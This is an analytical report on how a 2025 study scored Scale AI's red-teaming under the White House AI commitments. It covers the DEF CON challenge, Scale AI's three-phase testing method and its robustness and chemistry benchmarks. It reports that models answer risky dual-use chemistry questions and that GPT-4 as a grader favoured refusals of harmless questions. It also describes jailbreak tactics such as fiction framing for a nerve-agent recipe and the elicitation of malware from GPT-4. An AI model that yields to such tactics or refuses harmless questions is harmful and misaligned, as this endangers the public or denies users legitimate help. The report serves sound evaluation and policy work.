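# Scale AI's red-teaming score in the 2025 study of the White House AI commitments

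## Scale AI's pledge to the White House and the study that scored it

Scale AI is a San Francisco company that sells training data and testing services to AI developers and also builds its own AI products. In Scale AI's *Scale Appoints Paul Vogel as Chief Financial Officer* (2026), chief executive Francis deSouza describes an applications business for large companies and governments alongside the work for AI laboratories. DeSouza took over in August 2026, about a year after the founder left for Meta, according to Dina's *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (2026). Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), a Chinese news brief. The brief lists the US Defense Department and the Mayo Clinic among Scale AI's clients.

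In September 2023 Scale AI signed a list of voluntary AI commitments at the White House. The first item on the list is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent and, when it refuses, ask for a scene in a thriller in which a chemist teaches the recipe to an apprentice. If the scene contains a working recipe, the tester has found a weakness that the developer can fix before release. Red-teaming is internal when a company's own staff do it and external when independent outside experts do it.

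Two years after Scale AI signed the White House commitments, four researchers looked for evidence that the signatories had kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave Scale AI one of three points for red-teaming, or 33%.

### The commitments

The White House gathered signatures in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Scale AI joined on 12 September 2023 with Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists all eight. Apple became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024, the date given in GZERO Media's *Apple signs Joe Biden’s pledge*.

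There are eight commitments. Besides red-teaming, the companies promised to share information about risks, protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

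A company that breaks these promises risks only some embarrassment, and only if an outsider checks. Deccan Herald's *White House says 8 more companies have pledged to make AI safe* noted at the time that the measures "are not regulations and are not enforced by the government". Nobody set up a way to monitor them either, which Wang and colleagues regard as the main design flaw.

The 2023 commitments have no end date. The companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force, and they survived the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI. No such federal regulations exist yet. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 30 September 2026) reported that the United States would stick to self-regulation for the major developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had just signed a "Joint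 Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. President Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Scale AI did not sign the new commitment, so the 2023 text is still the standard for judging the company.

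### The red-teaming commitment, clause by clause

That text has two versions, and the differences matter for a company like Scale AI. The July signatories accepted the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Scale AI and the rest of the September group accepted a revised document, *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Its introduction adds a sentence saying that different AI actors "have different responsibilities depending on their roles" in developing AI.

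The commitment opens with a headline promise to red-team "models or systems", both internally and externally. The testing has to look at misuse, risks to society and national security, among other areas. The signatories acknowledge that robust red-teaming is essential for successful products, public confidence and national security. The September version makes another addition to the July wording, stating that they do so "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations".

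The companies also commit to advancing research on red-teaming, which the document treats as unsettled science. They will develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime", drawing on independent experts in the relevant fields, for all major public releases of new models within scope. The commitment sets no minimum number of testers or hours, and no result that a model has to achieve before release.

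In designing the regime, the companies promise to give "significant attention" to five risk areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model making it easier to design or acquire a weapon (nuclear weapons are not named);
- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities;
- the effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools, including control of physical systems;
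- a model's capacity to copy itself;
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

The September signatories promised this attention only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", a qualifier that the July signatories' pledge doesn't contain. A company from the September group can therefore argue that a narrow product doesn't need a test for self-replication, for example, but it would have to support that argument with facts about the product.

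The commitment ends with promises to support wider safety research, including work on how AI systems reach their decisions, and to disclose red-teaming and safety procedures in public transparency reports.

Under a scope rule at the start of the September document, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company". The July rule instead compared models with the industry frontier, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples, so a company that never built anything stronger than GPT-4 would have had no model in scope. Under the September rule, even a modest model counts if it is more powerful than the same company's previous best.

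A company that mostly builds products on other developers' models may have no "most advanced model" of its own to compare with, so on a narrow reading the detailed provisions never apply to it. But the headline promise covers "models or systems", and a product built on someone else's model is a system. The document is unclear about which reading is right.

### How the study scored the companies

Jennifer Wang of Brown, Kayla Huang of Harvard, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford posted the paper on 11 August 2025 and revised it on 24 September. An abridged version appeared on 15 October in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society. This report uses the full version because it has a table for each company with a reason for every score and, in most cases, a source. Different abstracts of the paper give the average score across all companies as 52%, 53% or 54%.

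The authors began by turning the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, which they call indicators. Each one rests on an excerpt from the commitments' own wording and is worth one point. A commitment has between two and seven indicators. Red-teaming has three:

- *internal red-teaming*, by the company's own staff;
- *external red-teaming*, by independent outside experts;
- *coverage of risks*, meaning that the red-teaming addresses every risk area in the commitment.

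The commitments contain no pass mark, so the authors also had to write criteria for what counts as enough. They refined the criteria during scoring as they found cases they disagreed on.

The study seems to mix up the two versions of the text here. For coverage of risks, it quotes the July wording, which lacks the qualifier "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". It also says that the September version names several companies' flagship models, but the July version does that. The missing qualifier makes no difference for OpenAI or Google, which signed in July. Scale AI signed the September version, which includes the qualifier, so this indicator held it to a stricter standard than it had promised to meet.

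For indicators that concern a particular product, the authors judged each company on its flagship model, or on a flagship system if the company generally does not build models. They used o1 for OpenAI and, for Scale AI, Donovan, its AI platform for military and intelligence users. They acknowledge that the commitments may also cover other products. Where they decided that an indicator did not apply to a company, they could award the point by default. Anthropic, for example, received all four points for marking AI-generated audio and images because it made no models that produce either.

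The study counted only what the companies themselves had disclosed by 31 December 2024, excluding press reports, leaks and outside analysis. The paper defends this as fair because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. Because of the cutoff, nothing Scale AI has released in 2025 or 2026 can affect its score.

The researchers searched mostly by hand, collecting blog posts, press releases, technical reports, policies and similar documents for each company. To catch what they had missed, they used a script to ask Perplexity, an AI search service, what each company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit each indicator. They checked the linked documents themselves and did not rely on Perplexity's answers. They reviewed hundreds of documents but do not claim the collection is exhaustive, because companies take pages down or bury them deep in their websites.

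Two of the study's four authors independently scored all 16 companies on 30 indicators, giving a source and a quotation for each of the 480 scores. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%. All four authors discussed the other 117 until they agreed on a score for each.

Wang and colleagues call agreement on 363 of the 480 decisions "substantial agreement", which is generous. Two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time, or on some 240 of the 480. About half of the final scores are ones, so chance agreement here was probably close to that, and 363 is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments, doubts about how they apply to each company, and uneven detail in what companies publish. A single point for a single company is therefore much less reliable than the overall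 ranking, in which OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. A red-teaming score consists of only three such points, so one changed decision moves it by 33 percentage points.

### What a zero means

A score of one means the authors found company documents good enough to show that the company had met that part of the commitment. A zero means they found no such documents, though the company may still have done something toward it.

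Palantir and Salesforce both scored zero for internal red-teaming, for different reasons that appear only in the study's written justifications. The study found no relevant evidence for Palantir. Salesforce had reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises, but nothing it published showed that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

A company may also have done the work without disclosing it. The authors acknowledge that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, was a promise to publish. Companies can have good reasons not to disclose, such as security or information that is not theirs alone to release. The authors still think it is right to judge companies on what they disclose, because the pledges were so public and the same companies have often advocated transparency.

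Red-teaming differs slightly from commitments such as securing model weights because the first commitment, which covers red-teaming, refers to the sixth. There, companies promised to disclose their red-teaming procedures in transparency reports for significant new public releases within scope. A company that made such a release and published nothing about red-teaming it broke that promise, even if its staff did the red-teaming privately. A company with no release within scope owed no report, so its silence is much weaker evidence against it.

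## The score of one in three and the evidence for each point

Wang and colleagues gave Scale AI its one red-teaming point, for external red-teaming, because the company took part in a public contest in August 2023. More than 2,200 people attacked AI models from eight developers in the contest, but none of the models was Scale AI's. The company got no point for internal red-teaming or for coverage of risks, because the researchers found no account of anyone red-teaming a system that Scale AI had built.

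### Internal red-teaming

To earn this point, a company must distinguish its internal from its external red-teaming, and the internal work must cover at least misuse, societal risks and national security concerns. Wang and colleagues found no internal red-teaming described for Donovan "or other models built by Scale AI". They acknowledged that Scale AI red-teams other developers' models before release but gave it no credit for that here.

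The study assessed Scale AI on Donovan, a system that helps military and intelligence staff plan operations and analyse targets. A red-teamer might plant a false sentence in one of several field reports about a clinic, ask such a system to assess the building from those reports, and see whether it describes the clinic as an arms depot. Scale AI may well have run tests like this on Donovan, but the study found no document in which the company said so.

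The study's findings on public reporting were similar. Scale AI had published what Donovan can do, what it is for and which uses of its services it prohibits, and it received a point for each. The researchers found no description of Donovan's limitations, no safety evaluations of it, no discussion of its effects on society and no results of adversarial testing. Scale AI had published a general framework for testing language models, including for societal risks, but not whether it had tested Donovan that way.

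A company can disclose that it tested a system, and for which kinds of risk, without revealing the weaknesses it found, which military customers may not want published. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that all the signatories could reveal more without harming their security or their business.

The researchers were stricter with some companies than with others. Adobe, Apple and IBM all described internal red-teaming but got zero because the risk areas were unclear. Microsoft got the point for having a team that looks for safety and security vulnerabilities in its models, and Amazon got it for describing manual red-teaming by its staff, although neither justification mentions national security. Scale AI would have got zero even under the looser standard, because the researchers had no description of internal red-teaming at the company.

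### External red-teaming

For the second point, the study requires a structured exercise devoted solely to external red-teaming and a description of what the external red team did. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, is not enough. The study's only justification for giving Scale AI this point is that the company "participated in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge".

The challenge took place at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, organised it with two nonprofits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. Participants had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops to complete as many of 21 challenges as they could. One was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number, and another was to make it invent a landmark, such as a fake ocean. Participants who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation for grading.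 According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people took part over two and a half days and made 6,384 submissions, of which the graders accepted 2,702.

The event was certainly external red-teaming, and Mislove (2023) uses that term in the White House's own account, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*. The organisers' press release, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, lists Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI as the companies that built the models, and Scale AI only as the builder of the testing platform. The organisers' later report also counts eight models, according to the summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), so there was no ninth model from Scale AI.

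Scale AI has not claimed otherwise. *Our Commitments to Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which the company published on the day it signed, describes Scale AI's role as developing the platform.

AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* says the organisers wanted Scale AI because they needed a secure place to store the models' access keys, which had to keep working while thousands of people asked for forbidden content. Most of the developers were already Scale AI's customers, and the company was storing similar keys for its work training their models with human feedback. At the end of February 2023, Scale AI agreed to take part.

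The platform worked poorly on the crowded conference network. Early on the Friday, failed logins used up people's registration codes before their accounts were created. Scale AI's fix put email addresses and passwords into web addresses, and they ended up in the organisers' security logs. AI Village removed the passwords from its logs, and Scale AI assured the organisers that it had cleaned its own. These were weaknesses in a Scale AI product, but the participants were there to attack the models and had not been asked to red-team the platform.

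Like Scale AI, Microsoft took part without supplying a model. The organisers included it for the expertise of its AI red team. Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft a zero for external red-teaming because it had not made clear whether outside experts had tested its models. Scale AI would also have received a zero under the same reasoning.

The point is also hard to reconcile with the other two verdicts on Scale AI. For internal red-teaming and for coverage of risks, the researchers declined to count work that Scale AI's own staff had done on other companies' models. But for external red-teaming, they counted an event where outsiders tested other companies' models using software that Scale AI supplied.

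The point looks like a mistake under the study's criterion, which concerns the work of an external red team and has no provision for contributions to research. There is some support for it in the commitment, because the sentence on which the indicator rests also includes a promise to advance red-teaming as an area of research. A platform that let more than 2,000 people attack eight models under the same rules arguably did that, and the organisers released the resulting conversations to researchers.

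The researchers had set out to use only companies' own disclosures, but for this point they cite a page by Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers. The exception does no harm in itself, since Scale AI had publicly confirmed that it was involved. However, Scale AI's statement makes clear what the involvement was, so the researchers could have noticed the problem there.

The timing is also a problem, because the challenge took place the month before Scale AI signed the commitments. The company had agreed to provide the platform more than six months before signing, and several months before the first seven companies made their pledges. The study's searches went back to the beginning of 2023, so work done before signing could count for any company. That is reasonable for measuring what companies do, but the challenge cannot show that Scale AI did anything because of its pledge. Wang and colleagues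 recognise this general problem and recommend that future commitments require reports clarifying whether companies changed their behaviour after signing.

Four companies received their external red-teaming point solely because of the DEF CON challenge: Scale AI, Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI. Unlike Scale AI, the other three provided models for participants to test, but the evidence for them is also weak. The commitment calls for "independent domain experts", but the participants included 220 students, and AI Village (2023) expected thousands of people to be trying red-teaming for the first time. The organisers had dropped image generators from their plans because disturbing pictures affect people more than text does. Stability AI's flagship in the study is Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, so the challenge cannot have tested it.

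### Coverage of risks

The third criterion, the hardest to meet, requires a company's red-teaming to cover all five risk areas listed in the commitment. For Scale AI, the researchers found no relevant evidence of red-teaming for specific risks. They considered its safety benchmarks, such as WMDP, and its red-teaming of OpenAI's GPT-4, but rejected both as evidence.

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a fixed set of multiple-choice questions that measures how much a model knows about dangerous subjects in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Every model gets the same questions, so researchers can compare their scores. A red-teamer has no fixed list and changes approach according to how the model responds. A chatbot might refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent but write the recipe into a thriller. A benchmark can show that the chatbot has the chemical knowledge, but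 someone has to try different requests to discover that it will give the recipe in a story.

The researchers were therefore right not to count creating a benchmark as red-teaming. They credited WMDP elsewhere, giving Scale AI its point for advancing AI safety research. Even if accepted here, the benchmark would have covered only part of the list, since its questions don't test for bias or self-replication. Creating a test is also different from publishing Donovan's results on it.

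The DEF CON challenge would not have filled the gap either. Its 21 tasks dealt mostly with false information, bias, privacy and computer security. In one, the participant had to persuade a model playing a systems administrator to grant administrator rights. That task comes close to two of the areas, cyber capabilities and the use of tools, although the model had no real network to control. None of the tasks in *Generative Red Team Challenge* concerned biological or chemical weapons, or a model copying itself.

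Only Anthropic and OpenAI received this point. Google missed it because its published red-teaming did not cover tool use and interaction with other systems. Amazon and Meta missed it for the same reason and because they lacked tests for self-replication, which Microsoft's testing framework also left out. But the justification for Anthropic's point also falls short of the stated criterion. It mentions only national security, trust and safety, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and omits tool use and self-replication, the gaps for which the other companies lost the point. Elsewhere, the study credits Anthropic with publishing evaluations of autonomous replication, so evidence existed for at least one of the missing areas.

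The study omitted the qualifier "where relevant", but Scale AI would also have scored zero on this point under the version it signed, because it had no published red-teaming of Donovan for any of the five areas. The company could reasonably argue that self-replication has little to do with a planning tool, but it could hardly say the same of cyber capabilities or connections to other military systems.

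### Comparison with the other companies

Scale AI's 33% is close to the 35% average for red-teaming. The 16 companies earned 17 of the 48 available points, and the median company earned one.

| Red-teaming score | Companies | Points received |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Anthropic, OpenAI | All three |
| 67% | Google, Meta, Nvidia | Internal and external |
| 33% | Amazon, Microsoft | Internal |
| 33% | Cohere, Scale AI, Stability AI | External |
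| 0% | Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce | None |

The five companies that scored 33% had disclosed different things. Amazon and Microsoft had described how their staff attack their own systems, while Cohere and Stability AI had let outsiders attack their models at DEF CON. The study cites no evidence that Scale AI had done either. Without the disputed point, Scale AI would have scored zero, as six other companies did.

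Salesforce is in that last group, although it had published more about testing its own products than Scale AI had. Besides its 19 internal exercises, it reported two external ones. Wang and colleagues gave it no point for the external exercises because they could not tell whether the two were structured and organised enough to count as a detailed regime. Salesforce's *Red Teaming xGen Text-Generation Model for Safety* also describes a hackathon that produced thousands of prompts and responses, many of them about harms that matter to business users. The hackathon targeted Salesforce's own xGen models, which the study took as the company's flagship. The study does not mention the hackathon in its reasons for Salesforce's three zeros.

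Each of Salesforce's zeros is defensible under the criteria, because the company had not supplied the detail they require. But the researchers did not hold Scale AI to the same standard. They wanted to know how Salesforce had organised its two external exercises, yet they accepted Scale AI's participation in a well-known event without establishing what that involved. As a result, Salesforce, which had reported 21 exercises, scored below Scale AI, which had reported none on its own systems. Anyone using the table to judge which company had done more to red-team its products would probably pick the wrong one.

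### The conflicting overall scores

The study also gives Scale AI more than one overall score for the eight commitments. The main text gives 36.7%, or 11 of 30 points, and the table explaining Scale AI's scores also adds up to 11. Four of those points are default points for marking AI-generated audio and images, given because Scale AI's flagship produces neither.

A chart of all 480 decisions gives Scale AI 12 points, or 40%. The extra point is for sharing safety information with other companies. Scale AI does not get that point in the table of reasons, because its partnerships are mainly commercial and the criteria explicitly exclude commercial partnerships. The total of 11 is therefore better supported. The 36% in a second chart is the average of Scale AI's scores on the eight commitments, not a rounding of the 36.7% that 11 points would give. That average includes the extra point and counts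 a commitment with two indicators as much as one with seven.

The scores in the text and the chart also differ for other companies. Microsoft has 83.3% in the text and 73% in the chart, while Palantir has 36.7% and 47%. Palantir's scores differ because the text lists it among the companies with no points for protecting model weights, but the chart and the table of reasons give it all three points by default, since it is not known to develop frontier models. The authors seem to have revised some scores without updating the text. They gave Scale AI no default points for the same three indicators, although they judged it, like Palantir, on a system because it generally does not build models.

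Scale AI's red-teaming score is one out of three in both charts and in the table of reasons. But the chart of individual decisions swaps the logos of Scale AI and Salesforce, though the company names printed below them are correct. A reader who goes by the logos will credit Scale AI with Salesforce's scores of 50% overall and zero for red-teaming.

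## The red-teaming that Scale AI sells

Scale AI launched its testing service in August 2023, a month before it signed the commitments. The service combined red-teaming with evaluation, which measures how well a model performs, and monitoring, which checks a model's answers after release and passes suspicious ones to a person. Scale AI said at the launch that OpenAI was already using the service to red-team its models. Scale AI now sells the service as Scale Evaluation. Most public information about it comes from Scale AI.

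### How Scale AI tests a client's model

*A Holistic Approach for Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Slack, Wang and four colleagues at Scale AI, gives the most detailed account of the company's red-teaming. They adapted their method from penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own computers. Scale AI and the client first agree on how people will use the model, which risks matter and what is out of bounds. They then list possible harms with help from specialists. For a model meant for schools, for example, education experts suggest what could go wrong in a classroom.

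Testing has three phases. In the first, software sends the model large numbers of prompts based on known attacks. This is cheap but rarely finds a new kind of weakness. In the second, generalists look for weaknesses that the software missed. They are skilled at manipulating models but don't need to know much about any particular danger. In the third, experts in fields such as biology, medicine and nuclear physics check the most worrying results and probe further. A generalist might get a model to explain how to make a dangerous chemical, but it could take a chemist to notice that the explanation is missing an essential step.

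The client receives a report that describes the tests, rates how serious each weakness is and gives examples, along with the testers' conversations with the model. According to Scale AI's *Test and Evaluation Vision*, the developer can add the successful attacks to a permanent test set and train the model to resist them. Scale AI also sells data for that training, so finding weaknesses can bring it more business. The client decides what to do about the report. DLA Piper's *Addressing legal risks in GenAI* (2024), a slide deck the law firm presented with Scale AI, states that customers manage training and deployment themselves.

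Software can do some of the grading too. Slack and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the better of two answers to ordinary questions, ten times for each pair. They swapped the order of the answers halfway through, because the position of an answer often affects whether a model picks it. They calculated the entropy of the votes, −Σ *r* log *r*, where *r* is the share of votes for the first answer, the second answer or neither. Entropy is zero when all ten votes agree and rises as they split. Human graders took the pairs whose entropy was above a chosen threshold. The researchers report that this method matched human preferences 86% of the time, with GPT-4 doing up to a fifth of the grading.

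GPT-4, the automated grader, made some errors with confidence. When one model refused a harmless question, such as what the symptoms of starvation are, and another tried to answer it, GPT-4 tended to prefer the refusal, while people preferred the answer. Slack and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4 favoured its own writing, but their figures suggest the opposite. GPT-4 agreed with the human graders on 76% of the pairs where they preferred a person's rewrite, and on only 54% of those where they preferred GPT-4's original. A grader biased towards its own writing would have agreed with them more often when they preferred its original.

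### Who does the testing

Scale AI has given very different figures for its red-teaming staff. It advertises "1000s of red teamers" on its product page, but claimed more than 100 in its 2024 slides with DLA Piper, many of them with "PhD-level expertise". Its published studies used far fewer people, with 41 in a 2023 experiment and ten full-time red-teamers in a later one. The larger figures may include contractors the company uses as needed, but it doesn't explain how it counts its red-teamers.

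Many of the testers are not academic specialists, and the 2023 experiment suggests they don't always need to be. About half of its participants answered a survey about their backgrounds. Of those, all the experts had a college degree, compared with 29% of the generalists, yet the generalists reported a higher success rate.

The product page advertises testing for misinformation, unqualified advice, bias, privacy, cyberattacks and dangerous substances. The 2023 paper has a longer list that includes models using software tools in ways their users did not intend.

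### The work on GPT-4 and other clients' models

Wang and colleagues cite the 2023 paper when they mention that Scale AI red-teamed GPT-4. The paper describes Scale AI's own research. The researchers chose GPT-4 because it was the leading model at the time, and they do not present the experiment as a job for OpenAI or a test before GPT-4's release.

The aim was to get GPT-4 to help with malware. An open-source scanning program sent 240 prompts ten times each and counted any answer containing computer code as a success. Fourteen generalists and 27 people with experience in information security or computer science then held conversations of up to five turns with the model. At each turn the tester saw two possible answers and continued from the more harmful one. One group of experts started from scratch, and the other received examples of attacks that had already worked.

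The generalists reported success in 80% of their conversations, and the experts who started from scratch in 46%. The experts with examples succeeded more often than those who started from scratch, even on tasks for which they had received no examples (52%). The scanner had the lowest success rate, despite its generous definition of success. Experts rated the harm in their successful conversations as more severe than generalists did.

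These results support using several kinds of tester, but the exact percentages mean little. The testers graded themselves on a five-point scale, and anything from three upwards counted as a success. Testers also marked 59% of the generalists' successful conversations as needing an expert to judge how harmful they were, so the generalists were often scoring answers they could not fully assess. Slack and colleagues think the generalists did better because Scale AI had selected them for their talent at red-teaming. The experts may also have graded more strictly, since they could tell when malicious code would not work.

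The evidence that OpenAI pays for red-teaming comes from Scale AI. Its 2023 launch announcement and *Responsible AI with Scale Evaluation for the Public Sector* (2024) both name OpenAI as a user of the service. OpenAI has confirmed a different relationship, in which Scale AI was a preferred partner for helping businesses fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own data. The launch announcement also named Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, but as companies that Scale AI supplied with data, which does not mean they bought red-teaming.

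Wang and colleagues cite only Scale AI's own documents as evidence that it red-teams other developers' models before release. Scale AI very plausibly does this work, given its long relationships with the laboratories, but outsiders cannot tell from these documents which models it tested, how thoroughly, or whether a developer changed anything as a result.

Scale AI's marketing sometimes overstates the company's official backing. On its product page, Scale AI says the White House selected its red-teaming product "to conduct public assessments" of leading models. This refers to the DEF CON challenge, whose organisers wanted the company for its secure key storage.

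### SEAL and its published tests

Scale AI's *SEAL* (2023) announced a research group, the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab, on 8 November, eight weeks after the company signed the commitments. Summer Yue, who had worked on Google's Bard chatbot, joined to lead it. Until then, developers had mostly written their own safety guidelines and hired Scale AI to apply them. The company argued that this duplicated work, made results hard to compare and could miss important risks. The lab would build shared tests and study how AI could help with red-teaming.

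Scale AI's lab has a test called *Adversarial Robustness*, last updated in July 2025, that ranks models by how well they withstand attack. Ten full-time red-teamers wrote 1,000 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers on subjects such as hate speech, illegal activities and self-harm. The red-teamers had passed through three rounds of interviews and had backgrounds ranging from chemistry to music education. To avoid favouring one developer, they wrote 91.5% of the prompts without targeting a particular model. A colleague who had seen none of the models' answers made the final selection.

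The red-teamers also graded the answers. A second person reviewed every grade, and the most serious category, "high harm", required three safety specialists to agree independently. Only high-harm answers counted in the ranking:

| Model | High-harm answers to 1,000 prompts | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | ±8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 | ±8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 13 | ±9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14 | ±9 |
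| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | ±10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20 | ±11 |
| Mistral Large | 37 | ±14 |
| GPT-4o | 67 | ±17 |

The margins of error for the first six models overlap, so their order means little. GPT-4o did clearly worse than those six. All eight models are old by now, and the table doesn't include the ones people use today.

The test probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve, because each attack was a single message, and in the GPT-4 experiment the success rate generally rose as conversations went on. Every model also received the same prompts, so the test is more a benchmark written by red-teamers than a red-teaming exercise. Scale AI told the developers which tactics had worked on their models but withheld those details from the public because attackers could use them.

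### Testing for the US government

FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that the Defense Department hired Scale AI in 2024, on a one-year contract, to devise a way to test and evaluate the department's language models. Scale AI also names the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office as a user of Scale Evaluation. Devising a test method is different from red-teaming a particular system, and neither source describes what the office tested or found.

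In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. The institute already had agreements to do its own testing of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The new arrangement was meant to open testing to developers of any size.

Under the terms Scale AI published, SEAL and the institute would develop tests together and Scale AI would run them. Developers would volunteer their models and decide whether to share the results with the institute and its counterparts abroad, so a developer could keep bad results from the government. The tests might cover mathematics, reasoning and coding, which have more to do with ability than safety. The institute would use any data it received to inform standards and policy.

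The partnership's first test appeared on 28 October 2026, twenty months later. By then the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the original deal as a research and development agreement, a standard arrangement for joint work between the government and a company. Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, said the government chose chemistry as the subject.

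The test, DualChem, has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, such as a process that could make either a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale AI tested about 30 leading models, which answered about half of the questions correctly on average. The best model answered roughly 67% correctly. The models' assessments of how serious a question's risks were often differed from experts' assessments. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered anyway.

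Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale AI, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. That finding is useful for understanding the models' safeguards, but the researchers also wanted to know how much a model helps a novice, which is harder to learn from a set of questions. Measuring that directly requires comparing what novices can do with and without the model.

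Like WMDP, DualChem is a benchmark, not red-teaming. Scale AI keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy but harder for outsiders to check. Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could not share details of its other work with the institute.

### The business since Meta's investment

Meta's 2025 investment valued Scale AI at $29 billion, according to Sina Finance. Alexandr Wang, the co-founder who had run the company, became Meta's chief AI officer but is still Scale AI's chairman. Although Meta's stake is non-voting, a developer that competes with Meta has good reason to be wary of hiring Scale AI as a red-teamer. Scale AI wrote in 2023 that red-teamers often work with unreleased models and so have to be "extremely trustworthy".

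Several longtime clients, including competitors of Meta, paused their work with Scale AI after the deal, according to *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026). The company cut roughly 14% of its workforce about a month after the deal. The share of the paused work that was red-teaming is unknown.

The deal also makes a plan from the 2023 *Test and Evaluation Vision* harder to carry out. Scale AI had proposed a network in which an outside organisation would red-team every member's models, collect findings from the members' own teams and warn them all about new weaknesses. This could be valuable, because an attack that works on one model often works on others. But Meta's competitors would now have reason to hesitate before sending Scale AI a list of their models' weaknesses.

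DeSouza, previously chief operating officer of Google Cloud, replaced Jason Droege, the interim chief executive. A new finance chief, Paul Vogel, starts in January 2027. Dina reads deSouza's appointment as a sign that Scale AI wants to sell AI applications to large companies, a business on course to overtake its data business within 18 months. Its recent deals with the Mayo Clinic and the law firm Simpson Thacher are for building custom AI systems, not for testing other developers' models.

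In December 2026 Scale AI confirmed another round of job cuts, in its frontier data team. A person familiar with the matter said the company had cut dozens of jobs. The team helps AI laboratories, including OpenAI and Google according to Faisal, refine and evaluate their models. Its work may well include red-teaming for the laboratories, but it is unclear whether any red-teamers lost their jobs. A spokesperson said the company was still investing in the frontier data business and was restructuring the team to suit its customers' changing needs.

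Scale AI had about 1,300 full-time employees in mid-2026 and was aiming for more than $1 billion in revenue that year. Both figures cover the whole company, so they don't show how much of its business is red-teaming.

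## Whether testing other companies' models meets the pledge

Scale AI tests models for a living, yet Wang and colleagues gave it a zero for internal red-teaming. They knew about its work for clients and set it aside in half a sentence, without explaining why it shouldn't count. Their reasoning seems to be:

1. The pledge concerns a signatory's own models and systems.
2. Donovan is one of Scale AI's own systems.
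3. Scale AI has published nothing to show that anyone red-teamed Donovan.
4. Therefore Scale AI has not shown that it kept the pledge.

The conclusion is about what Scale AI has shown it did, and the company may have done more. The conclusion follows from the three claims above, but each of them can be disputed.

### Whose systems the pledge covers

The headline promise is to red-team "models or systems", with no mention of whose. Scale AI's staff do red-team models, so on a literal reading the company keeps its promise. The scope rule also seems to support this reading. It limits the detailed provisions to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, so if Scale AI's own models are modest, almost any leading developer's new model would qualify.

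The rest of the White House document weighs against counting tests of other companies' models toward the pledge. Its detailed red-teaming regime is for "major public releases of new models", and a testing contractor doesn't release its clients' models. The signatories also promise to report the limitations and appropriate uses of each significant release, which is the developer's job. According to Wang and colleagues, the safety commitments are meant to have companies make sure "their products are safe before public release".

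If client work counted, Scale AI could spend a month attacking a client's chatbot, give military planners an update to Donovan that nobody had attacked, and still meet the pledge. Two companies could also claim credit for the same month of work, because the client could report it as external red-teaming by independent experts. It is hard to call the work internal, because the testers are Scale AI's own staff but outsiders to the company that built the chatbot.

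The study's reading of the main promise is therefore the better one. But in the same commitment, companies also promised to advance red-teaming research, and that promise doesn't depend on who owns the model. None of the three red-teaming indicators scores such research.

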